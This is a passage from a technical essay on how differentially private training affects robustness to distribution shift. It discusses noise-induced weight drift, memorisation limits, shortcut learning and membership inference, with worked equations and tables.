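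The conditions are demanding. With $q = 3$, the proof that plain gradient descent fails requires $d$ to exceed $n^4$ times the sixth power of the number of filters, and $n^4$ alone is 100 million for 100 examples. Shi and colleagues say they chose the setting to show that noise can improve accuracy, and that their signal-strength conditions aren't a guide to practice. Their test data also come from the training distribution, so the theorem is about accuracy without distribution shift.

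A second theoretical result relates more directly to distribution shift. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, studied a toy network in which each input feature has a coefficient $\beta = w_+^2 - w_-^2$, the difference between two squared weights. They generated 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the label. Many sets of coefficients fit such data perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent came closer to the true coefficients than full-batch gradient descent, and noise-only training came closer still. A model with nearly the right coefficients should remain accurate when the 95 irrelevant features change, although Sander and colleagues didn't test that.

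Small starting weights favour solutions that use few features, and in this network noise has an effect similar to shrinking the starting weights by an extra factor of

$$\exp\!\left(-2\gamma\sigma^2\int_0^t L(\beta_u)\,du\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $L$ is the training loss. Noise also pushes the solution in random directions, which works against this benefit, but the benefit was larger in the simulation. The analysis depends on noise that fades away as the training loss falls. DP-SGD's noise doesn't fade, and Sander and colleagues point out that fading noise would destroy the privacy guarantee. With constant noise, this network would never settle on a solution at all.

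### Two kinds of noise

Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because each batch is a random sample of the data. Sander and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter network on ImageNet with various batch sizes, without clipping, and kept the added noise in the average gradient fixed. After the same number of steps, the networks trained with small batches did better, even though they had seen fewer images. The same pattern had appeared earlier with DP-SGD, which does use clipping, so clipping can't be the only cause. With batches of 128, the added noise was larger than the gradient throughout training, but small batches still helped. Private training usually needs very large batches, which reduce this helpful randomness.

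Batch noise is a combination of training examples' gradients, so it can't move the weights in a direction in which none of those gradients has a component. If a pixel is black in every training image, for example, batch noise never moves a first-layer weight that multiplies only that pixel. Privacy noise moves every weight, including those that have no effect on the training loss.

### Noise in directions the data do not constrain

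The flat-minimum argument assumed an equally large perturbation in every direction. DP-SGD adds equal noise to every coordinate of the gradient, but the weights end up less noisy in sharp directions because the training loss pulls them back harder there.

Take a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, and suppose that its gradients are too short for clipping to matter. With batches of $b$ examples, the noise in the average gradient has standard deviation $s = \sigma C/b$, and one step is

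$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta s z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a fresh standard Gaussian value. Once the variance $v$ has settled, it satisfies $v = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 v + \eta^2 s^2$, so for small $\eta\lambda$

$$v \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Sander and colleagues find the same inverse relation between variance and curvature for linear regression, although their constant is half as large.

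The noise raises the average loss by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda v \approx \eta s^2/4$, which doesn't depend on the curvature. The weight moves less in a sharp direction, which cancels the larger rise in loss from a given movement. So DP-SGD's noise penalises curvature much less than the flat-minimum argument suggests. If the curvature varies along the floor of a valley, noise still pushes the weights towards the flatter parts, but the effective penalty grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$.

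On shifted data the curvature may be different. If it is $\lambda'$ and the minimum hasn't moved, the loss rises by

$$\frac{1}{2}\lambda' v \approx \frac{\lambda'}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\eta s^2}{4}.$$

In linear regression, the curvature for a weight is the average square of the feature it multiplies. A feature that stays close to zero in training but varies a lot at a new hospital would have a small $\lambda$ and a large $\lambda'$.

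If $\lambda = 0$, nothing pulls the weight back, so it follows a random walk, and after $T$ steps its displacement has standard deviation $\eta s\sqrt{T}$. The worked example uses $\sigma = 1.3$ and $C = 1$, as in the main private run on corrupted digits, with $\eta = 0.05$, $b = 256$ and $T = 11{,}700$ (about 50 passes over MNIST). These values give an $s$ of about 0.0051. The table shows the loss for one weight, in millionths.

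| Curvature on training data | Typical displacement | Added loss, familiar data | Added loss, shifted data with curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 380 |

If 1,000 weights were unconstrained in training and all had curvature 1 on the shifted data, the loss on that data would rise by about 0.4. This rise would not be visible in the model's accuracy on familiar data.

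The harm from noise should therefore depend on the type of shift. When the mix of known groups changes, the new data still vary in directions the training data covered, unless a group was very rare. Fog or a change in brightness, however, can alter inputs that hardly varied in training.

### Bright and foggy digits

Izmailov and colleagues found this kind of failure in Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sets of weights. Each set comes from a probability distribution that combines a prior, chosen before training, with how well the weights fit the data. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weights have no effect on the fit, so their values are random draws from the prior. These random weights harm predictions only on images where the pixel isn't black. In contrast, standard training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step,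 brings the pixel's weights close to zero.

Izmailov and colleagues found that a fully connected Bayesian network was 98.2% accurate on clean MNIST digits and a standard one 98.5%. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell to 22.3% on brightened digits and 43.2% on digits with Gaussian pixel noise, compared with 50.6% and 70.6% for the standard network. They then added noise only in directions in which the training images hardly vary. The standard network was very robust to this noise, unlike the Bayesian one. Noise in the directions of greatest variation affected both networks about equally.

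Private training could fail in the same way, because only the privacy noise moves a weight on a pixel that is black in every training image. This would fit the private LeNet's collapse on brightness and fog, and its steadiness under speckle noise, which multiplies pixel values and so leaves black pixels black. Neither Izmailov and colleagues nor Tursynbek and colleagues tested this link, so it is an inference.

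The drift may be too small for this explanation to hold. In the worked example it is 0.027, while the Bayesian network's Gaussian prior had a standard deviation of 0.1. Standard networks also start with random weights, and a common choice for a layer with 784 inputs gives them a standard deviation of about 0.02. The drift would raise that to only about 0.034. This increase could still matter, because Izmailov and colleagues found that smaller starting weights made standard networks trained without weight decay more robust to most corruptions. However, random weights on black pixels aren't always enough to cause a collapse. One approximate Bayesian method, which should also leave random weights on those pixels, reached 68.9% on brightened digits, better than standard training.

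A LeNet also needs a slightly different explanation. Its first layer, which is convolutional, slides small filters across the whole image, so none of its weights belongs to a single pixel. Raising every pixel by $c$ changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. If that change is large and negative, the ReLU sets the filter's output to zero everywhere, and the network loses the feature that filter detects.

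In MNIST-C, brightness raises the average pixel value by 1.44 standard deviations and fog raises it by 0.89. With the drift from the worked example, the sum of a filter's 25 weights would change by about 0.14, so brightness would shift the filter's output by about 0.2. The true drift is probably smaller, because the bright strokes in the digits partly constrain this sum. Izmailov and colleagues greatly improved a convolutional Bayesian network's performance on brightness and fog by using a prior that keeps filter sums small, which shows that these sums matter. LeNet's later layers could add to the problem, because they have separate weights for each part of the image and their inputs near the edges barely change in training.

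One result suggests that drift is not the whole explanation. Cutting the private LeNet's σ from 1.3 to 0.7 should have nearly halved the drift, but it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on brightened digits.

Researchers could test this explanation by training a fully connected network privately on MNIST and then setting every weight on an always-black pixel to zero. Accuracy on clean digits would hardly change, so any recovery on foggy or brightened digits would measure the damage those weights had done. Doing the same to a non-private network would show how much of the damage comes from the random starting weights. For LeNet, they could compare ordinary noise-only training with a version in which the noise added to each first-layer filter sums to zero. If fog accuracy barely improved in either experiment, drift in the first layer would not be the main cause, and clipping or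 poor tuning would become more likely explanations.

If drift is the cause, weight decay is an easy remedy. It acts like a small curvature in every direction, and it uses none of the privacy budget because it doesn't use the training data. In the worked example, adding a curvature of 0.01 would cut the drift of an unconstrained weight from 0.027 to 0.008.

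## Reduced memorisation as an explanation

Clipping and noise limit how much a model can learn from any one example, so private training reduces memorisation. The effect on robustness depends on what the model would otherwise have memorised. Memorising exceptions can hide that a model has learned the wrong pattern, but it can also be the only way to learn about a rare case.

### How much a private model can memorise

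Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how much a training procedure $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of one example $x_i$ in a dataset $S$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. If a model labels a scan correctly in 90% of training runs that include it and 30% of runs that leave it out, the scan's memorisation is 0.6.

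Privacy limits this number. If $p$ and $p'$ are the two probabilities and δ = 0, the two inequalities used earlier to bound stability give

$$p \le \min\big(e^{\varepsilon}p',\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p')\big).$$

The difference between $p$ and $p'$ can be largest when $p' = 1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, and there it equals

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This is the same expression as in the stability theorem, but memorisation compares training with and without one example, so an ε defined for adding or removing one example applies without doubling. The table shows the limits as percentages.

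| ε | Most memorisation possible | Highest accuracy on an example otherwise right 10% of the time | Highest accuracy on an example otherwise right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 27 | 78 |
| 3 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 99.97 | 99.98 |

At ε = 1 the limit is a real constraint, but at ε = 8 it allows almost complete memorisation.

Feldman also shows that average memorisation equals the average train-test gap, apart from a negligible difference due to training on one fewer example. This is because an example left out of training is a fresh example. Reducing average memorisation is therefore the same as reducing the train-test gap, and does not directly change the shift gap.

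### Shortcuts and exceptions

Suppose that in 95% of a hospital's training X-rays, patients with pneumonia were X-rayed on a portable machine and healthy patients were not. The other 5% are exceptions. A standard model and a private model both learn to use the type of machine as a shortcut, and both correctly label every X-ray that fits the pattern. The standard model also memorises the exceptions in the training data. The percentages below are invented and assume that half of the shifted data are exceptions.

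| | Standard model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training exceptions | 100 | 42 |
| Accuracy on fresh exceptions | 40 | 40 |
| Overall training accuracy | 100 | 97.1 |
| Overall accuracy on fresh data | 97 | 97 |
| Shifted accuracy | 70 | 70 |
| Train-test gap | 3 | 0.1 |
| Shift gap | 27 | 27 |
| Total gap | 30 | 27.1 |

The private model has almost no train-test gap, but it is no more accurate on any new patient. Its only benefit is that the hospital can now detect the problem from the training data, because the model's accuracy on the exceptions in that data is 42% instead of 100%.

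Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how memorisation can stop a model from learning the right feature. In their example, a model has to tell cows from camels. The animal's appearance is the core feature, which determines the label, and the background of grass or sand is the shortcut. In simulated data of this kind, the shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the core feature.

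When the data contained only those two features, the model learned the shortcut first, kept getting the exceptions wrong, and eventually switched to the core feature. When each example also had random details of its own, the model used those details to memorise the exceptions. The training loss then fell to zero, which left no training signal for learning the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model, which under certain conditions labels every training example correctly but labels new ones according to their background.

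This suggests that private training could help by blocking memorisation, since exceptions that share a core feature would still jointly push the model towards using that feature. But in the simulation, the core feature was reliable enough to explain the exceptions. If the core feature is less reliable than the shortcut, a model that can't memorise may still rely on the shortcut.

Suppose the shortcut gives the right label for 95% of the X-rays, and visible signs in the lungs give the right label for 90%, whether the shortcut is right or wrong.

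| Feature the model uses | Errors without memorisation | Errors if exceptions count for half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5% | 50% |
| Signs in the lungs | 10% | 10% |

Without reweighting, using the shortcut produces fewer errors, so private training doesn't steer the model away from it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly proves that relying on a shortcut can improve performance on data from the training distribution. The privacy constraint doesn't discourage this either, because a pattern shared by 95% of the examples hardly depends on any one of them.

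Reweighting or better features could make the private model more accurate on exceptions. Reweighting increases the penalty for relying on the shortcut, as the last column shows. If sharper images or more suitable pre-training made the signs in the lungs 97% reliable, those signs would be more accurate than the shortcut even without reweighting.

### Evidence from larger and smaller models

Small models have less capacity to memorise, so comparing them with large ones tests this explanation indirectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, weighting the four groups equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more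 than 60% of their worst group in testing.

The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so limiting memorisation wasn't enough by itself. Kulynych and colleagues' private CelebA models are consistent with this, since they did well on blond men only with importance sampling.

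Sagawa and colleagues explain their results by proposing that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, while a model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example for which that feature indicates the wrong label, and there can be far more of these. In a linear version of the problem, the squared length of the weight vector grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature. Training is biased towards shorter weight vectors, so the model learns to use the shortcut.

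A preference for less memorisation can therefore lead a model to the shortcut. Changing the data can reverse this without limiting memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded photographs from the larger CelebA groups until all four groups were equally large, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this small set had a worst-group test accuracy of 84.9%, almost the same as the 85% for private training with importance sampling, although the two experiments used different networks.

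Bayat and colleagues tested a different remedy, memorisation-aware training. They train two networks on separate halves of the data, so that each can predict labels for the half it hasn't seen. They then add the logarithms of these predicted probabilities to the main model's scores during training. If the earlier networks give a cow on sand a 5% chance of being a cow, the main model's loss on it starts at 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a cow on grass given a 95% chance. The main model has to learn something beyond the background to reduce the larger loss.

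The method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.6%. Estimated memorisation on Waterbirds also fell, especially for the minority groups. But the method also gives more weight to exceptions, so these results don't show that reducing memorisation alone would have produced the gains in worst-group accuracy. None of the models had a privacy guarantee.

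Memorisation can also be harmless. In a regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues added very faint random details to each example. The model learned the true curve and used these details only to fit errors in the training labels, so its predictions for new examples stayed close to the curve. Preventing that memorisation would have brought little benefit.

### Learning from rare examples

Blond men in CelebA are rare, but the training set contains enough of them for a model to learn what they have in common. Other kinds of example appear only once, and Feldman argues that a model has to memorise these to get close to the best possible accuracy.

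He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird in different poses. In a long-tailed distribution, many of these are rare, but together they make up a large share of the data. If a training set of $n$ examples contains just one from some subpopulation, that subpopulation might make up about $1/n$ of all data, in which case memorising the example's label would help on similar new cases. Or it might be so rare that the model will almost never see another case. The model can't tell which from a single example, so the best strategy is to memorise both kinds.

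Feldman proves that when a training example is the only one from its subpopulation, getting it wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to a model's expected error, where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In one calculation, there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, failing to fit those examples adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

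The argument assumes that learning one example's label changes the model's predictions for similar examples, and that the model can't work out the label from the rest of the data. With ten equally likely labels, a private model at ε = 1 could fit at most 27% of such examples on average. At ε = 3 the limit is 96%, so the theorem alone can't explain large losses under the weaker privacy guarantees that engineers often use. Clipping and noise can still make the model memorise less than the guarantee allows.

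Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating how each training example affected a model's predictions. On MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set. The model had memorised the training image, and removing it from the training set greatly reduced accuracy on the matching test image. Removing memorised examples as a group also lowered the model's overall accuracy. The models were trained without differential privacy, so the experiment shows that memorisation improved accuracy but doesn't measure how much private training lowers it.

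Private training seems to weaken this kind of influence. Suriyakumar and colleagues estimated which training patients affected their hospital models' predictions, and found that under private training, data from Black patients became less helpful for predicting outcomes for other Black patients. They also link the large loss of accuracy in predicting deaths to the small number of deaths in the data. But the length of the tail doesn't explain all their results, because private training also sharply lowered AUC for predicting vasopressor use, which they describe as having a small tail.

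*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that models memorise mislabelled and low-quality examples as well as rare ones that help on test data. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising wrong patterns can hurt a model when label noise is high, and it is unclear how well some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, without memorising those examples, a model could do worse on some shifted data that does not closely resemble any of them.

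### When a shift towards the tail penalises private models

Suppose that private training costs $c$ points of accuracy on common cases and $r$ points on rare ones. If the share of rare cases rises from $q$ to $q'$, the private model is behind on the shifted data by

$$(1-q')\,c + q'\,r$$

points. Its shift gap exceeds the standard model's by

$$(q'-q)(r-c).$$

A shift towards the tail therefore increases the private model's shift gap relative to the standard model's if and only if private training reduces performance more on rare cases than on common ones. With $c = 2$, $r = 20$ and a rise in rare cases from 5% to 50%, the private model's disadvantage grows from 2.9 points to 11, so its shift gap is 8.1 points larger than the standard model's.

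The drop in accuracy $r$ is not necessarily largest for the rarest cases. For instance, a standard model might recognise a subpopulation after one training example, while a private model needs ten, and each guesses among ten classes until then. If the number of training examples from each subpopulation follows a Poisson distribution, the expected accuracies, in percent, are as follows.

| Expected training examples | Standard model | Private model | Difference |
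|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 66.9 | 10.0 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 12.9 | 86.5 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

The private model falls furthest behind the standard model on cases that appeared a few times in training. Neither model learns much rarer cases, and both learn more common ones. Real models don't have such sharp thresholds, but Ramesh and colleagues similarly found that private language models needed many repetitions to learn a fact. The table doesn't cover a new scanner unlike any in the training data, for which the standard model would have no relevant examples to memorise.

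Feldman gives a more detailed calculation for two groups that make up five sixths and one sixth of 60,000 training examples. Each group has 5,000 subpopulations. Limiting memorisation to 0.5 adds at least 1.5 points of error on the larger group and 3.5 on the smaller one, or about 1.8 on average. If the model later served only the smaller group, the minimum added error would rise to 3.5 points.

### Membership inference and robustness

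A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that any record with a loss below a chosen threshold was a training example, because models usually have lower loss on examples they were trained on. If privacy and robustness were the same property, models that do better on shifted data should also resist this attack better.

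Mahajan, Tople and Sharma tested that idea in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*. They compared standard training with several domain-generalisation methods, which are meant to make models trained on data from a few sources, or domains, perform well on new ones. In one test, they trained models on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and tested them on digits rotated by 0 or 90 degrees. In another, they used chest X-rays from three sources, holding out one source each time.

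Models that were more accurate on the new rotations tended to resist the attack better, but there were clear exceptions. Random-Match was more accurate than invariant risk minimisation but more vulnerable to the attack. Random-Match encourages similar internal representations for images of the same class, while invariant risk minimisation looks for a classifier that works well in every training domain. When CheXpert was the held-out X-ray source, one method had a larger accuracy gap than another but was about equally vulnerable.

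A model can be more accurate on new images than another model and still be more vulnerable to an attacker who guesses which images were in the training set. In an invented example, models A and B both have a loss of 0.05 on every training image, and the attacker guesses that any image with a loss of at most 0.05 was in the training set. A has a loss of 0.05 on 80% of new images and gets the other 20% badly wrong. B gets every new image right, but less confidently, with a loss of 0.3.

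| | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model B has no accuracy gap, but the attacker can identify every training image. The attack accuracies are for equal numbers of training and new images.

However, this test is a flawed measure of privacy, because Mahajan and colleagues drew the training records from the training domains and the other records from the new domain. An attacker could do well just by noticing that the model has a higher loss on 90-degree rotations, even if the model hasn't memorised anything. The usual limit that ε places on membership inference doesn't cover this, because it assumes the attacker can't exploit a difference between domains. A fair test of memorisation would compare training images with fresh images from the same domains.

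The same problem affects their more positive finding, that models relying on stable features resisted the attack better. A model whose loss stays the same across domains gives this attacker less information, whether or not it memorises less. The theory by Tople, Sharma and Nori linking stable features to stronger privacy is limited in a different way, because it assumes that all the features that cause the label are known.

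A second attack shows how misleading accuracy on one shift can be. Mahajan and colleagues coloured some of the rotated digits and had an attacker guess from a model's output whether an image was coloured. This is attribute inference, not membership inference, and a guarantee about individual training examples doesn't prevent it. They then randomly changed the colours to test whether the models depended on them. The figures are percentages.

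| Method | Accuracy on new rotations | Attribute attack accuracy | Accuracy after colours change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2 | 97.7 | 25.3 |
| Random-Match | 96.8 | 83.0 | 28.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 95.4 | 97.9 | 25.4 |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7 | 69.9 | 93.4 |

All four methods did about equally well on new rotations, but only Perfect-Match did well when the colour changed. It trains on pairs of images that show the same original digit, and engineers usually don't have that pairing information. A model can be robust to one shift but not another, and neither result determines how much the model reveals about its training data.

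The most direct evidence comes from models that Mahajan and colleagues trained with DP-SGD at ε between 1 and 10, without the added colours. At the same ε, accuracy on new rotations still depended on the training method, and Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate than standard training. The difference was especially large on images of clothing when the privacy guarantee was weaker.
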